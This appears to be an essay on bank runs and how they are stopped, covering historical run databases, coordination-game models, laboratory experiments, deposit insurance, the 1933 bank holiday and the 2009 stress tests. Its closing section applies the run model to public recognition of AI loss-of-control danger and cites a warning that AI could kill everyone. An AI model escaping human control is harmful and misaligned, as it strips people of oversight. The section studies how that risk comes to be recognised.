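To learn whether a run can destroy a sound bank, economists need to study the runs that banks survived as well as the banks that failed. If they study only failures, they can find causes for them afterwards, as people can with revolutions that succeeded. American officials recorded bank failures, but nobody kept a systematic list of runs.

Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner compiled a record of bank runs for *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, using newspapers published between 1863 and 1934. Federal deposit insurance began only at the end of that period, so nearly all the depositors in their records could lose money by leaving it in the bank. The economists found 3,984 runs, and in 2,074 of them the bank did not fail. This fits poorly with Diamond and Dybvig's model, in which a run always destroys the bank and depositors who thought it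 could survive would have no reason to run.

### Reading old newspapers

The search began with 372 million articles, mostly from the Library of Congress's collection of scanned newspapers. Keywords and a cheap language model eliminated 99.8 per cent of them, including stories about foreign banks and riverbanks. A more capable model extracted each bank, date and event from the remaining 801,000.

Many of the remaining articles described the same events. More than 1,000 were about one company, the Knickerbocker Trust, in 1907. The researchers therefore grouped the articles by bank and used three language models to work out the order of events in each case: whether depositors ran, whether the bank closed its doors and whether it reopened. When the models' answers differed, the researchers used the majority answer.

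The researchers checked the database against four lists of events that they had not used to build it. For one list, eight students spent a month searching newspapers and found 271 runs. The database contained 94 per cent of those on national banks, which had federal charters. Across all four lists, the match was about 95 per cent for national banks and lower for other banks. These comparisons measure how many real runs are missing from the database, but not how many of its entries are false. The researchers report, however, that the models very rarely made either kind of error when the article was legible.

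The newspapers are probably a bigger source of error than the models. They covered small banks less, and a small bank that survived a run may not have made the news. That would make failure look more common after a run than it was. But the main results were similar among the largest quarter of banks.

Most of the analysis covers the 1,280 runs on national banks, because their accounts survive for the whole period. About one national bank in 430 had a run in an ordinary year, compared with one in 70 in a year of banking crisis.

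### Which runs ended in failure

The researchers ranked banks by strength using accounts from before each run. A bank ranked low if it had built up little past profit or relied on expensive borrowing instead of deposits. The formula for each year used only data from earlier years, so hindsight could not improve the ranking.

On average, a national bank had less than a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. A run raised that chance by 38 percentage points, but the increase depended heavily on the bank and the circumstances.

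| Run | Added chance of failing that year |
|---|---|
| Any run | 38 points |
| On a bank in the weakest tenth | 59 points |
| On a bank in the strongest tenth | About 10 points |
| While another bank in the city also had a run | 30 points |
| While no other bank in the city had one | 44 points |

Weak banks were also more likely to have a run. About 1.1 per cent of the weakest tenth had one each year, compared with less than 0.25 per cent of the strongest tenth. Multiplying these figures by those in the table gives the yearly chance that a bank would have a run and fail because of it or soon after. This was about 1 in 150 for the weakest banks and at most about 1 in 4,000 for the strongest.

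Even the second figure may be too high. Accounts do not show fraud or losses that a bank has not yet admitted, so some banks that looked strong may have been insolvent when their depositors ran.

The first figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Depositors may run because they have heard about a problem at the bank that its accounts do not yet show, in which case the bank might have failed even without the run. A run that started by mistake is the best test of what a run does by itself.

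### Runs that started by mistake

Newspapers traced 53 of the runs on national banks to a false report or misunderstanding. In one case, newspapers had mistakenly reported the closure of the First National Bank in Minneapolis instead of the one in Memphis. A run on the Merchants National Bank in Los Angeles began in 1910 when a famous boxer came to deposit his money and people mistook the crowd of onlookers for worried depositors.

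These runs are the closest in the records to the panic Diamond and Dybvig described, which almost anything could set off. They raised a bank's chance of failing by 11 percentage points, compared with 40 points for all other runs. The 11-point increase amounts to about six failures. For banks in the strongest third, the estimated effect was zero.

The First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, failed after a heavy run in January 1924, which several newspapers blamed on a false rumour. Even if the rumour was false, the bank was almost certainly insolvent. Federal officials judged all its assets doubtful when it closed, and its depositors recovered only 29 per cent of their money.

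The figure of 11 points is probably too low because of how the researchers chose the cases. They counted a run as a mistake only if a newspaper said that the original report was false, and a newspaper is more likely to say so about a bank that survives. If the Minneapolis bank had closed for good that week, the story about it might have seemed premature rather than false. The 53 cases could therefore omit runs in which a baseless rumour destroyed a sound bank. Adding three such failures would raise the rate to about 16 per cent.

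### Did depositors pay attention?

The accounts were a better guide to which banks would fail than to which would have a run. Suppose someone picks two banks at random, one that had a run the following year and one that did not, and guesses which is which from their accounts. The researchers' formula would be right 69 per cent of the time. For failures it would be right 87 per cent of the time, and tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. (They tested the formula on the data they had used to fit it, so all these figures are somewhat flattering.)

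| Event in the following year | Accounts alone | Accounts plus local and national conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any run | 69% | 80% |
| Run that the bank survived | 62% | 76% |
| Run that ended in failure | 84% | 88% |
| Failure, with or without a run | 87% | 90% |

The extra conditions in the last column include share prices, business failures and runs on other banks. They improve predictions most for the runs that banks survived, which the accounts hardly predict. If another bank in the same city had a run, a bank's own chance of having one the next year rose by about 3.5 percentage points, from an average of 0.4 per cent.

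Whether a run closed a bank also depended on the kind of news behind it. Runs that coincided with others in the same city were less likely than average to end in failure, which suggests that nervous depositors were also running on sound banks. Each extra percentage point on a state's business failure rate added about 7 percentage points to the chance that a run would close the bank. Bankrupt businesses do not repay their loans, so these depositors had good reason to fear losses.

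The three economists conclude that depositors are "sleepy". Banks that later failed already looked worse than others five years earlier, and anyone could read their accounts, yet most customers stayed. When striking news finally got their attention, they ran on strong banks as well as weak ones because they had not been following the accounts. Gorton and Ordoñez's model describes a similar calm, but in their model nobody looks because looking costs too much, whereas here the information was already public.

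The theory fits the pattern, but nobody asked these depositors what they knew. A customer in 1890 could read her own bank's accounts but could not compare them statistically with those of thousands of other banks. Ignoring the accounts was also a reasonable gamble, because even if every failure had occurred among the weakest tenth of banks, more than nine in ten of those banks would have survived any given year. Some depositors did leave, and deposits at failing banks fell by about 4 per cent of assets in the years before the banks closed. The others may not have been paying attention, or they may have known that their bank was weak and stayed because everyone else did.

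### Were the failed banks already insolvent?

Goldstein and Pauzner's model predicts panic runs on banks that are weak but still solvent, so it also fits the finding that runs close weak banks and spare strong ones. Ruling out panic would require showing that the banks were insolvent before the runs began.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, tried to do this with records of most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. In the years before a bank failed, its losses typically rose, its solvency deteriorated and it borrowed more from expensive sources. Before deposit insurance, many failures involved runs, but those banks had shown the same signs of weakness. Officials who sold off the failed banks' assets recovered little, which Correia and colleagues take as evidence that most of the banks had been insolvent.

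That conclusion depends on how much value the closure destroyed. At the bank in Clovis, depositors got back 29 cents on the dollar. Assuming they were its only creditors, the bank could have been solvent beforehand only if closing it destroyed at least 71 per cent of its assets' value, which is hard to believe. But if another bank's depositors got back 85 cents, a hurried sale that lost 15 per cent could explain the whole shortfall. Low recoveries are therefore strong evidence that panic didn't cause the worst failures, but weak evidence about what caused the mildest ones.

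In the newspaper records, banks that failed after a run had been slightly stronger than banks that failed without one, although both had been deteriorating for years. Runs may therefore have hastened some failures, and perhaps closed a few banks that would have recovered. But most failures did not need a run. Newspapers reported no run in 8,431 of the database's 10,341 failures, though they must have missed some.

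### Panics across whole countries

In *Banking Panics and Business Cycles*, Gorton (1988) examined whether panics involving many banks came at random. He found that in the United States between 1865 and 1914, a panic occurred whenever a leading indicator of recession reached a certain level. In his account, depositors were reacting to news that banks had become riskier.

This is strong evidence against sunspots but weaker evidence against panic runs in general, because in a global game they also begin when conditions cross a threshold. Gorton also found that the panics of the 1930s did not follow this pattern.

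Historians tend to notice banking crises with queues and government rescues. To find crises without panics, Baron, Verner and Xiong (2021), in *Banking Crises Without Panics*, searched for large falls in bank share prices in 46 countries from 1870 to 2016. An earlier version of their article, *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises* (2019), reports that about 30 per cent of the crises in historians' existing lists involved no panic. Canada had such a crisis during the Great Depression, as did Japan in the early 1990s. When a panic did occur, it came on average nine months after bank shares had fallen by 30 per cent.

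When bank shares fell 30 per cent without a panic, national output three years later was 2.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, according to MIT News' *Not all banking crises involve panics*. In the 2019 version, the figure for all such falls, with or without a panic, was 3.4 per cent. Panics without a large fall in bank shares had no significant effect on later output.

Baron and colleagues conclude that panics make crises worse but usually result from earlier losses. One objection is that some investors may have sold bank shares because they already feared a run, in which case the fall in prices did not reflect bad loans alone. Also, many of the quiet crises were quiet because governments had guaranteed the banks' debts or allowed weak banks to stay open. These crises show that losses can harm an economy without a run, but not that depositors would have stayed without that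 protection.

### Runs in the laboratory

Fear and bad loans usually occur together in a real run, but an experimenter can isolate the effect of people's expectations by keeping the payoffs fixed.

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment based on a currency attack. Heinemann's lecture slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, explain the design. Fifteen students in Frankfurt or Barcelona took part in each session, and each made 160 decisions. Each decision was between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and an attack that paid Y points, where Y was a random number between 10 and 90. The attack paid nothing unless enough students joined in, and a higher Y meant that fewer had to. In the harder version, for example, an attack worth 50 points needed eight of the fifteen students.

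In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each person saw only a private estimate of it, which could be wrong by up to 10 points. The theory predicts a single cutoff with private estimates but allows several outcomes when everyone sees Y. The table shows how high Y had to be, on average, before attacks succeeded.

| Safe payment and version | Best for the group | Predicted with private estimates | Observed with private estimates | Observed when all saw Y |
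|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, easier | 20 | 32 | 30 | 27 |
| 20, harder | 20 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 50, easier | 50 | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| 50, harder | 50 | 66 | 54 | 53 |

More than 90 per cent of the students used a cutoff, whichever kind of information they had. They attacked less readily when the safe payment was higher, as the theory predicts, and usually also when an attack needed more people. But the predicted cutoffs were up to 12 points too high, because the students were better at cooperating than the theory assumes. Making Y public also did not cause the instability that the theory allows, and outcomes were about as predictable as with private estimates.

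The implications for banks are unclear. The students gained by attacking together, whereas depositors gain by all keeping their money in, so if depositors cooperated as well as the students did, there would be fewer runs than the theory predicts. But the stakes were small, and students earned only about €14 to €22 on average. In one session with private estimates and much higher stakes, the cutoff in the second row rose from 42 to 56. People with their life savings in a bank may be even warier of relying on strangers.

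Garratt and Keister (2009), in *Bank runs as coordination failures*, used a game closer to Diamond and Dybvig's. Participants decided whether to leave money in a bank or withdraw it early, and too many early withdrawals counted as a run. Runs were rare when participants knew how many people would need their money, but frequent when that number was random. In an earlier version, Garratt's *Bank Runs*, the experimenters forced some participants to withdraw, and runs often followed even when the forced withdrawals were unlikely to make the bank fail.

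Diamond and Dybvig's basic model assumes that everyone knows how many people need their money. In laboratory experiments, runs hardly ever happened under those conditions. People seem to need some reason, even a poor one, to doubt that other depositors will leave their money in the bank.

In *Experimental evidence of bank runs as pure coordination failures*, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013) varied how many depositors had to stay in the bank for staying to earn more than withdrawing. Groups ended up in a run when many had to stay, and remained calm when only a few did. In between, either could happen, and a group's earlier experience affected the result. Self-fulfilling runs are therefore possible among real people even when nothing is wrong with the bank. They also cite a 2001 study by Boyd and colleagues that concluded many historical runs may have been of this kind, so the historical evidence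 is mixed.

Another experiment may help explain why runs spread through a city. In *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion* (2017), withdrawals at one bank made depositors at a second bank expect withdrawals there too, so they were more likely to take out their own money.

### What expectations decide

In laboratory experiments, fear alone can close a sound bank, but this seems to have happened rarely in American history. The evidence is much less clear for banks that were weak but solvent, because nobody has been able to count how many of them would have recovered without a run. Whether a bank failed depended largely on its fundamentals, and expectations had more influence on when it failed.

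In the newspaper records, about 35 per cent of national banks that suffered a run failed within 40 days, and nearly all the failures that followed a run came within about a month. Some of those banks had been in decline for five years.

Expectations also affected how much damage a run did. Banks that survived a run lost deposits worth about 7.5 per cent of their assets and cut their lending by a similar amount. When the run started by mistake, the loss was about 5 per cent. The deposits came back within two years, but lending was still lower after three. Mistaken runs made little difference to a city as a whole, because people moved their money to another local bank.

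Runs on weak banks preceded falls of more than 20 per cent in a city's deposits and lending, while runs on strong banks had no significant effect. In a sample of 30 large cities between 1917 and 1935, manufacturing was about 5 per cent lower a year after a run on a weak bank. A local slump could have caused both the run and the drop in output, so the run may account for only part of the drop.

### Before and after deposit insurance

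These survival rates come from a banking system that no longer exists, and they fell during the period. About 35 per cent of the runs in the newspaper database ended in failure before 1914, 60 per cent between 1914 and 1928, and 63 per cent from 1929 to early March 1933. The three economists suggest that the Federal Reserve, created in 1913, may have prevented runs on sound banks, so that the remaining runs hit banks that were beyond saving. Or it may have displaced private arrangements that used to help banks survive.

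Deposit insurance now covers small savers, so a modern run consists mainly of companies and wealthy people with balances above the limit. If these depositors are better informed than the crowd in Los Angeles, fewer runs will start by mistake and more will end with the bank failing.

The runs of 2023 are consistent with that. American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags* notes that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank were three of the four largest bank failures in American history, and that each failed after a massive run. Silicon Valley Bank was already insolvent at market prices. But these three failures cannot show how a strong bank would do in a run today, and few modern cases could, because governments now intervene so readily.

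The speed of modern runs is the best reason to doubt that strong banks would survive them as often as they once did. A bank in 1893 might close for a few weeks while examiners checked its books. Silicon Valley Bank closed the morning after its run began. A sound bank facing a run that fast would have only hours to prove it was sound, unless a central bank lent to it.

The warning signs have changed less. *Why Do Banks Fail*, a Cato Institute summary of research on failing banks, reports that bad loans rose before banks failed both in records ending in 1941 and in records from 1959 to 2023. A modern supervisor can therefore rely on the historical evidence to identify banks in danger, but not to judge how likely one is to survive a run.

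## How are runs stopped or prevented?

A patient depositor joins a run because she expects to lose by waiting. To stop a panic run, a bank or government has to make waiting the better choice however many others withdraw. Diamond uses his example of a bank with 100 depositors to explain how suspending withdrawals, insuring deposits and borrowing from the central bank can each do this. Twenty-five of them need their money early, and the bank pays $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Those who wait get $1.81 each if only those 25 withdraw early.

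### Making it safe to wait

If the bank suspends withdrawals after the 25th person, the other 75 will share $136 at date 2, no matter how many people were queuing. With deposit insurance, the government promises to pay whatever the bank cannot, whether people withdraw early or wait. A loan from the central bank gives the bank cash for any extra withdrawals, so it does not have to end more of its investments early.

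The table shows what a patient depositor gets by waiting. It assumes that the central bank charges no interest.

| Depositors who try to withdraw early | No protection | Suspension after 25 | Deposit insurance | Central bank loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | $1.81 | $1.81 | $1.81 |
| 60 | $1.16 | $1.81 | $1.81 | $2.28 |
| 80 | Nothing | $1.81 | $1.81 | $3.28 |

With the loan, people who wait get more when others withdraw. Each extra person who withdraws takes $1.28 and gives up $1.81, and those who wait share the difference. They would still get at least $1.81 if the central bank charged up to 41 per cent interest.

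With any of these protections, a patient depositor is better off waiting even if she expects everyone else to panic. The other patient depositors can work this out too, so only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw early. The bank then turns nobody away, the insurer pays nothing and the central bank lends nothing. Diamond describes suspension as "a threat that need not actually be carried out".

But depositors have to believe the promise. If all 100 depositors withdrew from the insured bank, it would owe them $128 and could raise only $100. A private insurer might not have the other $28 in a panic that hit many banks, and keeping enough cash in reserve would tie up money that banks could have invested. A government can make the promise without a reserve because it can raise taxes, including from the people who withdrew.

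A deposit insurance law also commits the government before a run starts, whereas someone has to decide during the run whether to suspend withdrawals or lend. Depositors who doubt that this decision will come in time still have a reason to withdraw. Diamond notes that the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the extent of the Great Depression on the Federal Reserve's failure to lend to banks. Lending can also cause alarm, as it did at Northern Rock.

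Suspension can also hurt people who need their cash. If Diamond's bank stopped paying after the 56th withdrawal and 70 people needed their money that day, 14 of them would have to go without.

### When the money is missing

These promises cost nothing in a pure panic because the bank's investments are good. But if each dollar invested will become only 90 cents, as in the earlier example of bad news, the bank will have $61.20 at date 2 after 25 withdrawals.

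Suspension then leaves 82 cents for each of the 75 people who wait. Everyone would rather have $1.28, so they all hurry to be among the first 25, and the suspension only determines who bears the loss.

A central bank loan does not stop this run either, because waiting still pays less than $1.28. If all 75 patient depositors leave, the bank must borrow $96 to pay them and can repay only $61.20. The central bank bears the whole $34.80 loss, and none of it falls on the depositors who caused the run.

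Deposit insurance stops the run, but it is expensive. The 75 people who wait are owed a total of $136, so the insurer must add about $75 to the bank's $61.20. The insurance would have cost nothing if the bank's investments had been good. Officials often have to decide before they know whether the investments are good, as Ireland's government did in 2008.

### Does protection encourage risk?

The usual objection to deposit insurance is that it lets a bank gamble with other people's money. The invented bank from the first section has $105 million of assets, $100 million of deposits and $5 million of owners' capital. Its managers might find a gamble that is equally likely to gain $20 million or lose $30 million. On average it loses $5 million, so nobody should take it.

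But the gamble would leave the owners with either $25 million or nothing, an average of $12.5 million, compared with the $5 million they have now. If it fails, the insurer has to pay $25 million. Insured depositors can ignore the plan, while uninsured depositors who heard of it would have a reason to withdraw their money or demand more interest.

One reply to this objection is that regulators can make the owners bear more of the loss. If the owners had $30 million of their own money in the bank, they would bear the whole loss and turn down the gamble. Diamond says that insurance may cause incentive problems if governments regulate banks poorly. Insurance may also weaken depositors' discipline of banks less than the objection assumes, since depositors before 1934 seem to have paid little attention to their banks' accounts.

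Governments can limit the insurance too, but this leaves large depositors with a reason to run. American deposit insurance covered only $2,500 per account when it began in 1934. In March 2023, the government promised to repay all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those with deposits far above the insurance limit.

Economists disagree about whether such sweeping rescues are necessary. In 2008, officials argued that singling out weak banks for help would stigmatise them and slow the recovery. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023) note in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* that this fear led governments to avoid selective rescues, leaving no recent evidence on whether it was justified. So they studied 1933, when the American government closed every bank and reopened them selectively.

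### The bank holiday of March 1933

The crisis began on 14 February 1933, when Michigan's governor closed all the banks in his state to prevent the failure of one in Detroit. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that the closure started the panic it was meant to prevent, because it confirmed people's fears that banks were unsafe. Over the four weeks to 8 March, cash held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30 per cent.

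Diamond's example has only one bank, so it leaves out the danger that closing some banks will alarm depositors at others. Closing Michigan's banks stopped withdrawals there but alarmed depositors in other states, who could still get their money. The governor of Indiana refused to declare a bank holiday, although a new state law allowed banks to limit withdrawals to 0.1 per cent. By 4 March, banks in every state had closed or restricted withdrawals.

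Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, models a policymaker who can make an attack harder. People draw conclusions about the status quo from the policymaker's decision. If people already have accurate private information, a more forceful measure never makes the policymaker better off. If their information is poor, a more forceful measure can help a strong policymaker and hurt a weaker one.

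By 3 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was also short of gold. The law required it to hold gold worth 40 per cent of the banknotes it issued, but it had only 24 per cent. Its directors asked for a national bank holiday. According to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, neither President Herbert Hoover nor President-elect Franklin Roosevelt seemed willing to take that step.

Roosevelt took office on Saturday 4 March. At 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March he suspended all banking in the country, using drafts that officials had prepared for Hoover. For a week, nobody could withdraw, deposit or transfer money. Shops gave more credit, and 28 people at a traffic court in the Bronx served one-day sentences rather than spend their cash on fines of $2 to $5.

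On 9 March, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day. Many members had no chance to read it first, according to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. The act allowed the Federal Reserve to issue emergency notes backed by banks' assets instead of gold. It also allowed a government agency to put capital into weak banks and officials to take over banks whose assets had lost value.

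Roosevelt then extended the holiday while officials sorted the banks into those that were sound, those that might reopen after repairs and those beyond saving. On 11 March he promised to ask Congress to cover any losses the Federal Reserve Banks made on emergency loans. The next evening he explained the plan on the radio and told listeners that it was "safer to keep your money in a reopened bank than under the mattress".

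On Monday 13 March, approved banks opened in the twelve cities that had a Federal Reserve Bank. Those in about 250 more cities followed on Tuesday, and the rest began to open on Wednesday. *Fighting "Fear Itself"* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2025) reports that nearly 11,000 of the country's more than 18,000 banks were open within five days of the end of the holiday. Nearly 4,000 never reopened or had to be reorganised.

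Customers queued to put their cash back. By the end of March, they had returned $1.18 billion, about two-thirds of what they had taken out during the panic.

### Why depositors came back

Silber argues that the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in the banks it reopened. The Federal Reserve could supply as much cash as those banks needed, and Roosevelt had promised to protect the Federal Reserve from losses. The public did not know about Roosevelt's promise, but newspapers had inferred a guarantee from the act. On 11 March, a New York Times headline read "Deposit Guarantee Seen in Bank Law".

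Other accounts give more credit to the president's speech, or to his later policy of raising prices and letting the dollar fall. In *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021) emphasise the work of bank supervisors, which they say the usual story leaves out. The later policy cannot easily explain why people brought their cash back within days. Officials also could not have examined thousands of banks thoroughly in a week, so the examinations alone did not justify so much public confidence.

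Yet depositors paid attention to the order in which banks reopened. Roosevelt had told them that a bank that opened later was in the same position as one that opened on the first day. But Jaremski and colleagues found that banks that reopened quickly gained more deposits than comparable or even stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later, and the difference lasted for years. If depositors had all fully believed in a guarantee, they would have had little reason to favour the early banks.

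This stigma moved money between banks and towns but had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered. Jaremski and colleagues conclude that governments may be able to help banks selectively without harming the wider economy, which would encourage less risk-taking. But in 1933 every bank was closed while officials decided, and a government that named weak banks while they were still open could start runs on them.

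The scale of the panic also made a coordinated response easier. While some states kept their banks open, each closure elsewhere gave depositors another reason to withdraw quickly. Once all the banks had closed, nobody could withdraw before anyone else, and officials had a week without runs. Because of the emergency, Congress also passed a major bill almost unread.

Panic alone was not enough, however. It had been spreading for nearly three weeks before anyone with national authority acted, and the deadlock ended only when Roosevelt took office. He could then act quickly because Hoover's officials had already drafted the proclamation and the bill. The government could also supply the cash it had promised.

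### A promise to warn

The bank holiday combined information with money and force. In *Panics and Early Warnings*, Basak and Zhou (2025) ask whether information alone could stop a panic. For example, an official might immediately announce that a bank is not doomed, but people could still run because the bank may fail if enough of them withdraw their money.

Their simplest example has two depositors and a bank that may be bad, middling or good. Whatever the depositors do, a bad bank fails and a good one survives. A middling bank fails if either of them withdraws. Suppose both depositors think the bank is bad with 10 per cent probability, middling with 70 per cent and good with 20 per cent.

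Each of two depositors can withdraw immediately and get $1. A depositor who never withdraws gets $2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. A depositor can also wait and decide later, but withdrawing late from a failing bank pays only $1 − c, where c is the cost of the delay. Neither depositor can see what the other does.

If she expects the other depositor to stay, leaving her money in is worth $1.80 on average. If she expects the other to withdraw, the bank will survive only if it is a good one, so staying is worth 40 cents on average. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to stay, and also for both to withdraw.

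Suppose the official announces that the bank is not bad. The chance that it is good rises from 20 to 22 per cent. If a depositor expects the other to withdraw, staying is worth 44 cents to her on average, so she still does better to take her $1. Announcing that the bank is middling would not rule out a run either, because each depositor would still have to guess what the other would do.

Basak and Zhou propose a different announcement. The official promises to send a public alert shortly, but only if the bank can no longer be saved. An alert would mean either that the bank was bad from the start or that it was middling and someone had already withdrawn.

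Anyone who waits will withdraw if the alert comes, because staying would then pay nothing, and will stay if it does not. Anyone planning to withdraw either way would do so at once rather than risk losing money by waiting. The only sensible choices are therefore to withdraw immediately or to wait and follow the alert.

For someone who waits, the worst case is that the other depositor withdraws immediately. The alert will then come unless the bank is good, so waiting is worth

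0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (1 − c) = 1.2 − 0.8c

This is more than $1 if c is less than 0.25. In general, if p is the chance that the bank is good, waiting is better whenever c is less than p/(1 − p).

| Cost of delay | Withdraw now | Wait, if the other withdraws now | Wait, if the other waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.12 | $1.89 |
| $0.20 | $1.00 | $1.04 | $1.88 |
| $0.25 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.88 |
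| $0.30 | $1.00 | $0.96 | $1.87 |

When delay costs 20 cents, each depositor should wait even if she is sure the other will panic. Both wait, so the alert comes only if the bank is bad, and a middling bank survives. If delay costs 30 cents instead, a depositor who expects the other to withdraw should withdraw too, so a panic is possible again.

If both have waited and no alert comes, they learn only that the bank is not bad. They were not reassured when the official announced this at the start. But now each also knows that the other has waited, which made sense only for someone who intended to stay unless the alert came.

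The alert must also account for withdrawals. If it depended only on whether the bank had been bad from the start, a depositor would get no warning when the other depositor's withdrawal had just caused a middling bank to fail. Waiting would then be worth less than 50 cents to a depositor who expected the other to withdraw, so she would withdraw immediately.

### When a warning would work

Depositors must trust the official to know when failure has become unavoidable, and to say so. An official who only wants to prevent failures has no reason to withhold the alert, since silence cannot save a doomed bank, but one who would rather slow the collapse does. Officials who wanted to avoid alarming the market about Silicon Valley Bank might have struggled to convince depositors that they would issue such an alert.

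A false alert would make everyone withdraw and could destroy a sound bank. If officials often failed to send an alert when they should, depositors would have less reason to wait for one. Basak and Zhou find that the method still works if such failures are rare enough.

Waiting must also be cheap, which is difficult to achieve at a bank. Their model of a bank run assumes that the bank is safe until some bad event, such as a wave of loan defaults, arrives at an unknown time. The model guarantees that everyone will wait if the chance of the event arriving before the alert is less than

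e/(1 − e) × (gain from staying ÷ loss from leaving too late)

Here e is the lowest chance that any depositor gives to the bank being strong enough to survive even if everyone withdraws. Suppose e is 20 per cent, and a depositor gains 2 cents per dollar by staying with a bank that survives but loses 50 cents by leaving too late. The limit is then 1 per cent. If the bad event is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 180 days, the alert has to come in less than two days. If deposit insurance reduced the loss to 10 cents, the alert could take up to nine days.

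A bank may fail as soon as the bad event arrives, so even a very quick alert may come too late. Basak and Zhou suggest that officials could still send one in time if banks settled withdrawals at a fixed time each day, such as 4 p.m. Without that delay, a promised alert is better suited to preventing a run than to stopping one.

Depositors must also be unsure whether to stay or leave, because that doubt makes them wait for the alert and follow it. If both were certain that the bank was not good, they could both withdraw immediately, however little they would lose by waiting. Reassuring them too early can also cause trouble, because an official who first rules out that the bank is bad removes some of this doubt.

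When people have different private information, not everyone needs these doubts. A depositor who is sure the bank is not good may still wait if she thinks others are less sure and will wait too. With the payoffs from the example and private signals like those in a global game, a bank without an alert would fail if half or fewer of its depositors could bring it down. With an alert that had a 10 per cent chance of coming after the bad event, a bank would fail only if about 9 per cent or fewer could bring it down.

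One alert may not be enough if depositors keep receiving news, because each new report gives them another reason to withdraw. Officials would then have to promise another alert soon after each report. An earlier paper, *Diffusing Coordination Risk* (Basak and Zhou, 2020), studies lenders who decide one after another, at times they cannot choose. Frequent public tests of whether the borrower has survived so far can prevent panic in that case too.

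A disaster alert is much better at stopping people from taking an irreversible step than at persuading them to take one. Basak and Zhou say that an alert could not persuade investors to commit money to a project that needed many of them to join. An alert also does not save a bank that is already doomed, and it makes everyone leave at the same moment.

### The stress tests of 2009

Basak and Zhou compare their alert with US officials' 2009 stress tests of the 19 largest American banking companies. The government announced the tests on 10 February and published the results on 7 May. Bernanke said in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that the tests were meant to reduce investors' unusually wide uncertainty about future losses.

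More than 150 examiners and analysts estimated how much each of the 19 companies would lose in 2009 and 2010 if the recession proved worse than expected. The estimates totalled about $600 billion. Ten companies needed a combined $185 billion in extra capital and had already covered $110 billion of it. The ten had 30 days to produce a plan for the rest and six months to carry it out. By 9 November, nine of them had met the requirement, according to a Federal Reserve (2009) press release.

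As in the model, officials promised information before they released it, and investors had a reason to wait. A Federal Reserve (2009) statement on 6 May gave the hour of publication and described what the results would contain. But investors had been waiting for 86 days by then, far longer than the limits in the numerical example.

Government support probably made that wait less risky. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Plan* included both the tests and help with capital. On 23 February, the *Joint Statement by the Treasury, FDIC, OCC, OTS and the Federal Reserve* (2009) promised that the government would ensure banks had the capital and cash they needed. A company that did badly in the tests could therefore expect government capital if private investors would not provide it.

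The results also differed from a disaster alert, which in the model is a signal for depositors to abandon the bank. Officials published how much capital each company needed, and the Treasury promised to supply it if necessary. Bernanke stressed that the exercise was "not a solvency test", and officials did not declare any company beyond saving.

Basak and Zhou cite several studies that judged the tests effective. But the government offered information and capital together, so we cannot tell from this episode how well a warning would have worked without the money. They also cite an argument that European stress tests were less effective because they came too late. That comparison is evidence about timing only if the European tests were backed by equally firm promises of capital.

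## Would recognition of AI loss of control spread like a run?

The bank models describe people who face the same danger, guess what the others will do, and can act at any time. Applying them to AI loss of control requires deciding who the depositors are, what counts as withdrawing, and what collapses when enough people act.

In the regime change game, the status quo is the position that AI loss of control calls for no action beyond what companies and governments already do. Recognition happens when that position is abandoned. This can happen without any change in the AI systems that week, just as a run can happen without any change in the bank's loans.

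The people who could bring the position down have less in common than a bank's depositors.

| Who | What acting means | Cost of acting alone | Does acting pay more when others act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and company employees | Saying publicly that the danger is serious | Ridicule or a damaged career | Yes |
| Officials and legislators | Proposing strict rules | Blame for holding back a valued industry | Mostly |
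| Voters | Asking for action | Very little | Slightly |
| Companies | Slowing development | Customers, staff and investors leave for rivals | Uncertain |
| States | Slowing their own companies | A rival state takes the lead | Uncertain |

Strategic complementarity is clearest for speaking up. The tenth researcher to voice a worry risks less than the first, and an official who proposes strict rules is safer once colleagues have done the same. A voter risks very little by telling a pollster she is worried, so she has no reason to wait for others. Complementarity is less clear for slowing down, because a company might gain more from racing when its rivals slow.

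### The cost of speaking alone

In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned in a public post that AI could kill everyone. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised the post as vague, with no proof and no specific examples for regulators to act on. A hundred people giving the same warning would not have supplied that evidence, but readers would have found it harder to attribute the warning to temperament than when it came from one person.

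The threshold 1 − c from the regime change game illustrates the effect of this cost. Suppose a researcher would lose goodwill worth 7 units by speaking, and would gain 10 units if the no-action position then fell. Her cost c is 7/10, or 0.7, so she speaks only if she thinks the position has at least a 70 per cent chance of falling. If everyone is like her, the threshold is 0.3, and the position falls only once it is weak enough for 30 per cent of them to bring it down by speaking.

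Now suppose, using invented numbers, that evidence of danger builds up steadily. At first 95 per cent of people would have to speak before the position fell, and this share drops by 5 percentage points a year. Each person estimates the share to within 2 points and decides afresh each time, without learning from earlier silence.

| Cost of speaking (c) | Share of speakers needed when the position falls | Years until it falls |
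|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 13 |

With the highest cost, more than twelve and a half years pass before anyone speaks. The position then falls within three months, and everyone has spoken within ten. A higher cost prolongs the silence by years but does not make it end more gradually.

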